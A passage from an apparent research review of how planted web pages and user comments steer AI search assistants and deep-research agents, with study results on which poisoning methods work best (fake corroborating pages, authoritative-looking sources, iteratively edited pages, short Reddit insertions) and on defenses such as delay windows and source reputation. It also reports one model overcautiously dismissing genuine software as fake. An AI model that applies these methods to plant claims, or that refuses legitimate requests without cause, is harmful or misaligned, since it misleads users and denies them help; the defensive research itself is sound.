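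#### After the broadcast

In a Chinese television demonstration in March 2026, journalists got assistants to recommend an invented wristband, with ranked lists as the main example. The network of accounts posting paid articles did not shrink afterwards, but the share of the core Bilibili accounts' paid articles with titles promising a ranking fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The share with titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%.

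The bicycle campaign used ranked lists in its articles until the end of August, then dropped most of them within days. Many of its new articles warned that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then offered the client's "real" position. The change coincided with a bulletin about GEO from the Chinese internet regulator, but Tang and colleagues can't show that the bulletin caused it. A filter trained in the spring to spot ranked lists would have missed many of these articles by the autumn.

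The study did not measure how quickly the articles reached AI answers, and speed is probably less important to these clients than persistence. Among clients with at least 50 articles, each client's longest campaign typically ran for more than six months. Speed matters more when articles are copied across platforms. When a fixed pair of accounts on different platforms published articles with the same title, the second typically appeared 32 minutes after the first. An assistant that looked for confirmation an hour after the first article was published could have found the same claim on two platforms under two names.

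### The Pravda network

A dispute over Russian propaganda also concerns whether publishing more increases influence. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. It publishes millions of articles a year but has few human visitors.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, argued in March 2025 that the Pravda network floods the web so that AI systems will absorb its claims. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread, putting each claim in three ways: neutrally, with a leading question, and as someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, about a third repeated the falsehood and 56 (12%) linked to a Pravda article.

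Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates in a small audit of four chatbots. Of the answers, 8% referred to Pravda sites and 5% repeated disinformation. Most answers that mentioned such a site also included a warning that it was disputed or unverified. They argue that chatbots refer to these sites when reliable outlets have written little about a claim, so data voids explain the references better than successful manipulation does.

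Differences in the questions could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to have spread and included prompts designed to bring them out, so its figure describes a bad case rather than everyday use. Its results also included few links, so the chatbots could have picked up the same claims from other sources. The audit by Alyukov and colleagues used questions closer to ordinary ones, but its small size makes it a weak test for rare failures.

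The two are compatible, since NewsGuard's explanation is about what the network is trying to do, and a data void is one way it could succeed. They differ on whether the number of articles matters. If it does, the network should be able to affect answers on well-covered subjects too. If data voids are the cause, one page per void is enough, and most of the network's millions of articles are unnecessary.

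The other evidence leans towards voids, rather than volume, as the explanation. Single pages were enough in the Abu Dhabi study, and extra articles brought diminishing returns in the Fudan one. Tang and colleagues found no link between how much a client published and how often assistants named it. Volume may still help a publisher who can't predict where the next void will open, since they can cover thousands of minor claims and wait. If voids are the main problem, fact-checkers could provide much of the defense by publishing reliable pages on obscure claims early, whereas if volume itself were the problem, operators would need to block the network's sites and their copies.

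### Failures and missing times

None of these cases includes timestamps for a false report about a developing event, where an hour's delay would matter most. At best, they show that the hot dog ranking reached AI answers in under 24 hours and bixonimania within 45 days. The Abu Dhabi team tested breaking-news claims, but only weeks after the claims were published.

Case reports also can't show how often planting works. A scammer whose number never reaches an answer has no reason to mention it, and a reporter whose hoax fails usually has no story. Ten known successes could come from 20 attempts or 20,000. Notopoulos's failure became public only because Germain had already succeeded. Some successes also go unreported because nobody notices the campaign.

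The GEOHunter data are unusual because they include failures. Across Bilibili and Baijiahao, 453 of the network's accounts had published paid articles for the clients in the team's main test. The assistants cited 17 of these accounts, or just under 4% (13 of 62 on Baijiahao and 4 of 391 on Bilibili). A collection of case reports would have included only those 17. The assistants would probably have cited more of the accounts if the team had asked more questions.

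## Laboratory tests of how models treat new, planted and unsupported text

Claude never repeated Germain's hot dog ranking, but its answers couldn't show why. Researchers can test what a model does with a planted page by supplying the search results themselves. They save real results, add or alter a page, and compare the model's answers with and without the change. Nothing false goes online, so they can also test health and financial questions, which the Fudan team ruled out. However, most of these tests assume the search has already found the planted page.

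### From planted page to recommendation

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, gave 13 models 44 questions that called for a product or service in health, finance, law or consumer technology. The models could search as often as they liked. A program intercepted their Google searches and answered most of them with ten saved copies of real results, after replacing the top one or top three with pages promoting a particular brand. The first search for each question always returned planted text. An attack counted as successful if the final answer recommended the brand.

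The team tried six kinds of planting on every question, which made 264 attacks per model.

| What the team planted | Average success, 13 models | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the AI | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden claims, worded as facts | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A search snippet naming the brand, on a page that does not | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page posing as an institution's | 14.2% | 27.3% |
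| Three agreeing pages that seem independent | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An authoritative-looking page and two others that cite it | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Across all six kinds, the attacks' success rate averaged 13.4%, ranging from zero in 264 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate depended more on the model than on the subject. In the Claude, GPT and DeepSeek families, attacks worked more often on the cheaper model, so people on a cheaper plan may have weaker protection without knowing it.

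On Gemini 3 Flash, the team also varied the number of planted pages. One page succeeded 39% of the time, two agreeing pages 55% and three 77%. Neither extra copies of the same page nor the pages' position in the results made much difference. The model evidently gave weight to agreement between sites that looked separate. Such agreement is easy to produce, as the matching headlines in the Chinese network of paid articles show.

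Prompts and agent software also changed the results. Telling the model to examine its sources and check them against each other lowered the success rate on all three models tested, including from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. Running the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, helped two of them but raised the success of the fake institution on Gemini 3 Flash by 31.8 percentage points. A rate measured on a model alone is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a product built on it.

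Some attacks shifted the answer towards the attacker's claim without producing a recommendation. The team scored this shift from 0 to 1. When the authoritative page and its two citing pages produced no recommendation, 15% of answers still shifted by at least 0.3. The figure was under 3% for hidden text, which almost never worked, so chance probably explains only a small part of the 15%.

Claude's perfect score may partly reflect too much caution. When the team asked about add-ons for OpenClaw without planting any text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed the genuine software or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases. It did not do this with a rival agent or ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. GPT-5.4-mini gave useful answers in all 10 cases, but when three planted pages promoted an invented add-on, it recommended the add-on and supplied the installation command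 every time.

The model failed here even though it had resisted more than 99% of the attacks in the main test. Yimeng Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT models rely heavily on what they learned in training, since GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question. That knowledge would help with well-known antivirus programs but not with an unknown add-on, as in a data void.

GPT-5.4-mini also drafted the planted pages and judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 checked a sample of those judgments and agreed with all of them, but no second model judged every case.

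### Claims and commands

Hidden claims worked better than hidden instructions in the endorsement study, and a later experiment found that visible claims also worked better than visible instructions. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, 2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours. They saved the pages each model's search returned and chose a real business to promote. The business was missing from the original list in seven of the eight combinations of question and model, and came third in the other.

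A second AI model then edited one of the saved pages. After each edit it received the new ranking and tried again, up to 20 times, while the other pages stayed the same. The team compared 23 editing techniques. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, and never did so in 160 runs with unedited pages. This 50% success rate is somewhat inflated, because 32 of the trials used only techniques that had already done well. In the 92 trials that covered every technique, the rate was 43%.

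Visible claims, such as a ranking presented as the page's own opinion, reached first place in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 2 of 12 for visible commands to the AI. An operator that screens pages only for commands would miss the more effective text.

Repeated attempts mattered most with Sonnet 5. None of its 46 trials in the full comparison succeeded on the first edit, but 12 had succeeded by the twentieth. Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score in the endorsement study came from single attempts with fixed text, so it doesn't show that the model would withstand an attacker who keeps revising. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and tasks.

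An attacker could make these revisions in private, as the researchers did, and publish only the version that worked. When Caville and colleagues retested the successful edits in fresh sessions, the business came first 94% of the time with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet. But those sessions used the same surrounding pages, and a live search might return different ones.

### Changing only the date or the site's name

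New pages might also benefit from their dates. Many search systems use a language model as a *reranker* to reorder the passages they retrieve. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether dates affect that order by adding invented publication dates to otherwise unchanged passages.

Researchers tested whether publication dates change a model's choice between two passages that human judges rated equally relevant to a question. After the model chose one, they labeled it as published on January 1, 1980 and the other as published on January 1, 2025, then asked again. Llama 3 8B switched to the passage with the later date in 25% of these pairs. Qwen2.5 72B, the least affected of the four models in this test, switched in 9%.

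A second test gave seven models released in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, lists of 100 passages to rerank. The team dated the top passage 1926, the next 1927, and so on down to 2025 for the last. After reranking, the top ten passages were on average 0.8 to 4.8 years newer than the original top ten, depending on the model and the set of questions. Each year corresponded to one place in the original list, so these passages had come from about one to five places further down on average. The largest single move was 95 places.

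Both tests probably overstate the preference for new text. The passage the model had ranked higher always received the older date, so any change of order, even a random one, would tend to make the winners look newer. Giving every passage the same date in a comparison run would have shown how much of the reordering was random. The dates in the paired test were also decades apart, while a page planted this morning may compete with one from last week.

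In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a more realistic task. They collected 144 questions whose answers typically change over days or weeks, and gave the models the correct pages mixed with misleading ones. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Some reliance on dates is reasonable here, since the newer page is usually more accurate about the latest facts.

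Swapping the site names lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. The two swaps used different sets of misleading pages, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a trusted address can matter more than a recent date.

The team also gave outdated pages new dates without updating their claims, and made false versions of correct pages by changing a name or other detail. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell as the mixture became harder:

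| Pages supplied to GPT-5.4-mini | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only pages with the correct answer | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages added | 64.6% |
| Outdated and off-target pages added | 55.6% |
| Redated and false pages also added, on suspicious-looking sites | 43.1% |
| The same pages with the site names hidden | 34.0% |

The model had the correct information in every row. Even when the false pages came from sites with suspicious names, it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B did about as badly, with its accuracy falling from 70.1% to 34.7%.

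The date on which a system collected a page can mislead a model too. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) describes an experiment on 595 pages in which five open models received an older and a newer version of a page. Changing the assigned collection dates redirected the models' answers. This could lengthen the correction lag if an assistant has both a corrected page and an old copy collected more recently from elsewhere.

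### Older search spam and pages written for AI

A page can influence the model only if the search returns it. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests how often ordinary search spam fails at this step. The researchers collected 1,000 spam pages that had reached Google's top 50 results through older tricks, such as repeating popular search terms or building networks of sites that link to one another. They then ran the same searches three times on each of nine AI search systems.

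The systems did not search at all in 15.7% of cases. When they did, the spam page was missing from the results 98.2% of the time. When it was present, the final answer left it out 85.2% of the time. The share of spam that got through all three stages was therefore:

(1 − 0.157) × (1 − 0.982) × (1 − 0.852) = 0.0022

That is about two attempts in 1,000. But the study counts a page as blocked whenever it fails to appear, even if the system didn't recognize it as spam. When the team entered the systems' rewritten queries into Google, 98% of them no longer brought up the spam page, so the rewording may account for much of the protection. ChatGPT also skipped the search for 75.8% of the queries, mostly because it treated strings of keywords as statements rather than search requests.

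Pages designed for AI search did better than the old spam. The team built 450 product pages in nine equal groups: seven used new techniques, one used an older spam method, and one was plain. It then asked the systems for recommendations only from the domain hosting these pages. An even split would have given each group 11% of the test pages retrieved. On Perplexity, plain pages supplied 7% and the older spam method none. Pages broken into shorter passages supplied 28%, and pages written to match the system's likely rewrites of the query supplied 20%.

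These percentages compare the researchers' pages only with each other, so they don't show how often such a page would beat a genuine one. The versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in the test refused to open the pages. Pei Chen and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5, so the results are also old by late 2026 standards.

### Adding text to pages that agents already read

An attacker can avoid much of the difficulty of getting planted text into search results by adding a comment to a page that searches already return. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this on *deep-research agents*, which run many searches and combine the results into a long report. They asked three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and canceling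 a subscription.

Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from open posting sites. Reddit supplied 54% to 71% of these pages, and YouTube and Facebook supplied most of the rest. The agents often retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions. For example, OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions about a product comparison. Among commercial agents, Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from open posting sites, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's agent.

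To simulate planting, the researchers intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the snippet of one frequently retrieved page. They did this only when the agent's own search returned that page, so an attack could fail at the search stage, as it could on the live web.

| Agent | Runs in which the altered page came up | Reports naming the invention, when it came up | Reports naming the invention, all runs |
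|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 38% to 51% of reports, but this covers only runs in which the altered page came up. Over all runs, the range is 22% to 37%.

Longer source texts weakened the attack but didn't stop it. When the agents received whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end of up to three of them, 18% to 31% of all reports named the invention. The attack's success also depended on the subject. When the altered page came up, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%.

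The simulation leaves out some of the difficulties of a real attack. A moderator may delete the comment, and a search engine has to reread the page before the new text can appear in its results. Zhang and colleagues also chose their target pages from the agents' search records, whereas an outsider would have to guess them from ordinary searches. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, and newer models might treat the added text differently.

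### When the search never returns the page

After an early version of the study became public, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements reported that people were already trying this kind of manipulation. The researchers then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements and similar substances. These questions were more varied than those in the main test, and the altered pages came up in only 21.5% of runs. When they did, the report named the invented substance 46.5% of the time, close to the rate in the main test. The overall success rate was the product of the two:

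21.5% × 46.5% = 10%

Most laboratory tests measure only how often a page influences the answer once the model has it, not how often a search returns the page. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) criticizes GEO research for this, because studies often give the model a rewritten page without checking that a search would still return it. The chance that a search returns a new page on an unknown site can be close to zero, as the unsubmitted pages in the Abu Dhabi experiment showed. If a search returned a planted page for one relevant question in 100, even the 31.4% success rate on Gemini 3 Flash would mean about three successes per 1,000 questions.

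The laboratory rates may, however, be too low for data voids, where the model has no genuine pages to compare with the planted one. The endorsement study always left at least seven of the ten original results in place.

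## Delay windows and the trade-off between freshness and vetting

The simplest defense against unchecked pages is to allow time for someone to check them. Under a *delay window*, an assistant ignores a new page, or gives it less weight, for a fixed period after publication. A three-day window would have kept Germain's hot dog ranking out of AI answers on its first day, along with every accurate page published that day.

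No operator of a major assistant appears to have announced a delay window, and the live experiments rule out a general delay of a day or more for most of them. At least half of the assistants in the Fudan tests cited new pages on the first day, and ChatGPT repeated the hot dog ranking within 24 hours. DeepSeek did not cite the Cactus Gravity Protocol pages in their first week, either because it has a long delay window or possibly because its search system never found them. An operator could still hold back new pages on selected subjects without saying so. The evidence on delaying new material therefore comes from other systems, such as Wikipedia and software registries.

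### A model of the trade-off

Let S(t) be the chance that a false page is still undetected at age t. A delay window of d days then lets through a share S(d) of false pages and delays every true page by d days.

The example below is an illustration with made-up numbers. In it, the undetected share halves at a regular interval h:

S(t) = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

Suppose some users ask whether a famous singer has died. Many people are trying to confirm the report, so h is 12 hours. Interest fades faster than that, with half of the questions coming in the first six hours, half of the rest in the next six, and so on. Other users ask whether a common painkiller is safe to take with a blood-pressure drug. Few experts read new pages on this, so h is 30 days, and the questions arrive at a steady rate for three years.

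| Window | Singer: false pages stopped | Singer: questions that come before a true page is usable | Drug: false pages stopped | Drug: questions that come before a true page is usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 29% | 50% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 1 day | 75% | 94% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 7 days | Over 99% | Over 99% | 15% | 0.6% |
| 90 days | Over 99% | Over 99% | 88% | 8% |

A one-day window makes the assistant almost useless for news about the singer, yet it stops hardly any false pages about the drug. A 90-day window works much better for the drug, because older pages can answer most questions in the meantime. An operator would therefore have to set the window by subject. Even that can fail, because if a regulator recalls the painkiller, a 90-day window would hold back pages about the recall when people need them.

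The trade-off also depends on what share of new pages are false. Zubiaga and Jiang (2020), in *Early detection of social media hoaxes at scale*, collected 4,007 reports of celebrity deaths from Twitter, of which 15% were fake. If 15 of 100 new web pages about such deaths were also false, a one-day window in this example would stop about 11 of them and withhold all 85 true pages. The delay would be worthwhile only if believing a false report did several times as much harm as missing a true one for a day.

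### How fast people catch bad material

Real curves can replace the made-up ones for three kinds of bad material: Wikipedia hoaxes, malicious software releases and web domains registered by attackers.

| Age | Wikipedia hoaxes flagged | Malicious software releases withdrawn | Attackers' domains detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 92% | 88% | 7% |
| 1 week | 94% | 98% | 30% |
| 1 month | 96% | – | Under 50% |
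| About 1 year | 99% | – | About 90% |

The Wikipedia figures come from *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016), the software figures from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), and the domain figures from *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026). All three studies cover only cases that were eventually caught, so the true detection rates are lower. Among these cases, a one-day wait would stop most of the hoaxes and malicious releases but few of the domains.

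#### Wikipedia's hoaxes

Kumar and colleagues studied 21,218 articles that Wikipedia's editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Trusted editors *patrol* new articles, looking at each one and either approving it or flagging a problem. In the study's data, they patrolled 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day. The table measures each hoax's age from when it was patrolled. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that point, so they caught most of them during the patrol itself.

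Extending the delay window from one day to one week would have stopped only two more hoaxes per hundred. A hoax that survived the first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year.

These few survivors matter because S(d) counts pages, not how long they mislead people. Drawing straight lines between the figures in the table gives a rough estimate that the average hoax stayed up for about ten days in its first year. A one-week window would stop 94% of the hoaxes but remove only about 5% of this time, because most of the hoaxes it stops would have vanished quickly. A 30-day window would remove about 17%. Kumar and colleagues found that the long-lived hoaxes received fewer views per day than the others but more in total, and 24 hoaxes had more than 10,000 views each.

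#### Wikipedia's hold on search indexing

The English Wikipedia already has a delay window for search engines. According to Wikipedia's *Controlling search engine indexing*, a new article that nobody has patrolled carries a "noindex" tag, which asks search engines to leave it out of their results. The hold lasts until a reviewer approves the article or it is 90 days old. Wikipedia's RfC on noindexing unpatrolled articles, a community discussion, proposed the hold because such articles might be defamatory or copied from elsewhere.

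Search engines may index an unreviewed English Wikipedia article after 90 days. By 2022, reviewers had a backlog of 14,000 articles and could not finish within that limit. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Extend PageTriageMaxAge (noindex) for unpatrolled articles at enwiki* records their request to extend the hold on indexing indefinitely. One organizer estimated that only about 100 of some 750 authorized reviewers did a significant amount of reviewing.

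Opponents argued that a hold lasts longer than its official length. One of them wrote that Google may stop visiting a page that carries the tag and could take up to three months to notice its removal. Other websites copy Wikipedia's articles without the tag, so a search engine may treat a copy as the original. The same contributor admitted that nobody outside Google could verify these effects. Reviewers later cut the backlog to 142 articles, and supporters of the longer hold gave up after further objections.

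No one appears to have published a count of the hoaxes the hold has kept out of search results. The hold probably also delays new articles from reaching some AI answers, since several assistants draw on the Google and Bing indexes. But an assistant might still read a held article through a live fetch or find it on a copying site. The hold doesn't cover false sentences added to old articles. Kumar and colleagues left such sentences out of their study because Wikipedia has no tag for a single false fact, so their detection times may not apply to these additions.

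#### Minimum ages for software packages

Programmers build software from *packages*, ready-made components downloaded from public registries. An attacker who steals a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version of a popular package, and automated tools may install it within minutes. Several tools now wait until a version reaches a minimum age. The package manager pnpm has waited one day by default since version 11. In July 2026, GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a three-day default for Dependabot, which proposes package updates.

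Before that default, projects had to turn the wait on themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had done so by the end of April 2026. Seven days was by far the most common choice, and none of them dropped the wait entirely during the study. The update tool Renovate introduced a wait in 2019, before the current wave of attacks, because authors could withdraw a package from the npm registry within 72 hours of publishing it, which broke the software of anyone who had already adopted it.

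Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

This is the best evidence that a short wait can work, but it covers only attacks that somebody noticed and documented. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* concedes that a wait does little against a backdoor that lies dormant. Those documented attacks also took place while many users were installing new versions immediately, which may have helped expose them.

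#### Blocks on new domains

The security company Palo Alto Networks recommends that businesses block any web domain for 32 days after it is registered or changes owners. It says malicious domains are most likely to be identified in this period, though it accepts that this will also block some harmless sites.

Its research team, Unit 42, published the main evidence for the block, *Newly Registered Domains*, in 2019. It reports that more than 70% of new domains were "malicious", "suspicious" or "not safe for work". But the suspicious group includes parked domains, which have an owner but no real website, and the "not safe for work" group includes gambling and adult sites. Only 1.27% of new domains were malicious, so the block withholds about 78 other domains for each malicious one, although many of those others have nothing a reader would miss.

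Newer data suggest that 32 days is too short to catch most bad domains. Mashood and Nabeel examined about 1.16 million domains that attackers had probably registered and that security tools first detected between January and May 2026. The domains' median age at detection was 60 days. Some had probably sat unused for weeks, so the typical domain did not necessarily do harm for two months.

Detection times also vary widely within a single type of abuse. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports a median of 1.4 days for phishing domains that imitated the US Postal Service and 440 days for those that imitated Microsoft. An operator that based its delay window on the overall median would wait too long for the first group and not nearly long enough for the second.

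A domain's age is also a poor substitute for a page's age. A block on new domains would have missed every Fudan test page on Medium, YouTube or Sohu, because those sites are many years old.

#### Preprint screening

Preprint servers such as arXiv also hold papers briefly before posting them, usually for days rather than weeks. Screeners check whether a paper fits the server's subjects and looks like research, but they don't peer-review its findings. This helps explain how the bixonimania papers stayed on Preprints.org for about two years, and how papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers got onto arXiv. A longer hold would not have stopped these papers unless somebody had used the extra time to read them closely.

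### When nobody checks the page

A delay window helps only if somebody detects the false page while the assistant waits. Programmers have argued about this since minimum ages for software packages became popular. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait rely on others to install the bad version first and suffer the consequences. In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) adds that past detection times may not hold once everyone waits.

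William Woodruff, whose 2025 essay did much to popularize the waits, replied that detection doesn't depend on victims. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that he pointed to security companies that earn money by finding malicious packages quickly. Wikipedia's patrol supports this view, because assigned reviewers caught most hoaxes before many people could have read them. Among hoaxes that lasted at least a week, those with more daily views tended to disappear sooner, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.23).

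Woodruff's reply works less well for ordinary web pages. A scanner can recognize code that steals passwords, but it can't determine whether the invented supplement Ulvexa is safe for infants. No industry inspects every new blog post for false claims, and fact-checkers usually choose claims that are already spreading. A page written for AI may also have hardly any human readers, as in the Chinese network of paid articles. If assistants ignored that network's articles for a week, the articles would probably still be unchecked, and S(7) would be close to 1.

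Data voids are the clearest case of delay windows failing. The planted pages in the Abu Dhabi study, including the successful breaking-news ones, were 25 days old when the team collected its answers, so a three-week window would not have stopped any of them. Bixonimania would have outlasted any window an operator could reasonably choose.

Software tools also show how an exception can defeat a delay window in a data void. By default, pnpm waits one day before accepting a new version, but it accepts a younger one if no older version meets the programmer's requirements. A similar exception would let an assistant use a true new page when it would otherwise have no answer, but it would also let in false pages on any subject that no older page covered, which is the situation the seller of Ulvexa creates. A strict window would at least make the assistant say that it had found nothing reliable, until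 the window ran out.

### Outwaiting the window

Attackers can also register domains long before they use them. Liu, Li and Xu (2021), in *Strategically Aged Domain Detection*, looked for domains that had little traffic for months or years and then a sudden surge. They classified 3.8% of these as malicious, about three times the rate for newly registered domains. The attackers behind the SolarWinds breach, which reached many organizations through a software update, registered one of their domains in 2018 and left it dormant for two years. That was long enough to outlast a 32-day block on newly registered domains and to build up a harmless record.

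Planning ahead works especially well for scheduled events. Suppose an attacker publishes a page a month before an election, with the wrong closing time for a county's polling stations. The county notices on the morning of the election and posts a correction. With a three-day window, an AI system can use the attacker's page but not the correction, its main competitor, when people need it most.

An attacker can also publish something harmless and change it later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep, which wrote a script that was safe at the time of any review but downloaded the current version of another component when it ran. An attacker could later replace that component without touching the script. A web page is even easier to change, since its owner can edit the text once the delay window has passed.

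An operator could respond by starting a new delay window for each edited passage. It would have to save and compare versions of the page, ignoring trivial changes such as a new date or advertisement. This would also delay honest corrections, unless the operator could tell them apart from attacks.

### What waiting costs

A delay window does the most harm when the newest page replaces advice that has become dangerous. During a wildfire, this morning's evacuation order may contradict last night's, and a one-day window would leave the assistant with the older one. If a manufacturer recalls a baby formula at 8:00 on Monday, a three-day window keeps the notice out of answers until 8:00 on Thursday. Until then, the assistant can still recommend the formula based on old reviews. Unlike an error caused by a false page that slips through, this one would result from a rule the operator chose.

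The delay window also slows corrections. A false page that has already passed the window remains usable while a new page debunking it has to wait, which can lengthen the correction lag by as much as the full window. Stored copies of the false page can extend the lag further.

Software tools deal with this by exempting urgent fixes. Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately and delays only routine ones, by three days. The exemption is important because earlier research cited by Tanaka and colleagues has shown that running outdated packages is itself a security risk. But attackers can imitate urgent fixes to get the exemption. In the comments on Brockmeier's article, one reader suggested letting a package skip the queue if it came with an official vulnerability report, and another replied that anyone can issue such a report. Similarly, anyone can put "urgent recall" at the top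 of a web page.

Santos-Grueiro found a similar difficulty with another safeguard in pnpm, an optional setting that refuses a release if its publication records are weaker than those of earlier releases. The setting flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. It also refused a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, and this refusal caused 14 of the 16 failed installations among 1,000 popular packages. None of the variants Santos-Grueiro tested distinguished a recent fix of this kind from an attack.

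An assistant could avoid part of this problem by dropping a claim as soon as its publisher withdraws it, while still delaying any new claim on the same page. The window would then no longer delay a publisher's correction of its own mistake. The baby formula recall would still not reach answers on Monday, because the notice is a new claim on a new page.

### Lower weight and labels

A full hold is the strictest form of delay window. An assistant could instead give new pages less weight when it ranks search results. If it halves a page's score on the first day, a planted page that would have scored 0.9 scores 0.45 and falls below an established page with 0.6. A true report about a wildfire has its score halved too, but it can still reach the answer if older pages are much less relevant.

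In a data void, if the planted page is the only result, it still ranks first when its score is cut from 0.9 to 0.45. Lower weight is therefore most useful on well-covered subjects, where a new page already has the most competition. For example, it could stop a false page from displacing good ones on a question about vaccines, but it would not have stopped the hot dog ranking.

An assistant can use a new page without delay and tell readers how new it is with a visible label, such as "published today". Neither publishers' dates nor crawl dates are fully reliable, but the date when the operator's own crawler first saw the page or passage is harder to fake, so the operator should base the label on that.

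The label should also be visible only to the reader, not to the model. In the laboratory tests, several models tended to prefer passages with later dates, so adding "published today" to the text a model reads could help a planted page. An operator could avoid this by adding the label after the model has chosen its sources.

It is unclear how much a label would help readers. Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of Wikipedia articles, one real and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they tended to trust well-formatted articles. A label would give readers a fact the text alone can't show, but they would still have to decide what to do with it. This may be enough for the singer's death, because a reader who sees that the only source is an hour old can wait or look for a second report. A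 parent who asks about Ulvexa may not realize that the page's age matters, and the label would be gone after the first day.

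## Source reputation and corroboration as defenses

An operator can also vet a new page without waiting, by checking who published it or whether other pages agree with it. *Source reputation* is a score or label, based on a site's or author's record, that affects whether an assistant uses their pages. A *corroboration requirement* is a rule that an assistant states a claim as fact only if several independent sources support it. A known newspaper's report can pass a reputation check at once, and a widely covered event can soon pass a corroboration check, so for ordinary news both defenses keep answers fresher than a delay window does. They are least effective on open posting sites and in data voids, where planted pages do best.

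### From a site's score to a page's rank

A reputation filter first needs a score for each site. *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset of 2,672 web domains, records four signals that can contribute to such a score: the domain's age, its popularity, the number of fact-checks linked to it, and whether Google lists it as a security threat. Most domains lack some of these signals. Only 26% appear on the popularity list, 2.5% have a recorded fact-check, and Google lists just two domains as threats. *AuthorityBench* (2026) instead uses PageRank, which gives a site a high score if other high-scoring sites link to it, regardless of what any particular page contains.

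The operator can then drop every page from a low-scoring site, or keep the pages and lower their rank. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the milder option with a simple formula:

final score = similarity to the question × source score

They gave peer-reviewed articles a source score of 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50, users' posts 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30. Multiplying the source score by similarity gives 0.36 for a forum post with a similarity of 0.90 and 0.57 for a journal article with a similarity of 0.60, so the article ranks higher. But if the best journal article has a similarity of only 0.35, it gets 0.33, and the forum post ranks first.

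The test used ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of them planted. With the change, the share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%, but the number of top-five places held by planted documents fell only from 16 to 14, out of 50. On two questions they gained a place. This can happen because a planted forum post is rated 0.40, while an honest page from an unknown source is rated 0.35. The planted documents carried accurate labels, such as "user-generated". The filter was less effective when the researchers gave planted documents the label of a better source.

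### One score for a whole site

Many reputation systems give every page on a site the same score. *DREAM* (2026), a method for grading the reports of research agents, shortens each cited URL to its root domain and has a language model rate that domain once. Government agencies and leading universities get 9 or 10 out of 10, while social media and unverified blogs get 1 to 3.

A site-wide reputation score can't separate good posts from bad ones on an open posting site. A doctor's careful explanation on Reddit and a supplement seller's fake testimonial would have the same rating, so a filter based on it would admit or exclude both. Excluding all open posting sites would also have removed about a fifth of the pages that deep-research agents retrieved in the Reddit experiment.

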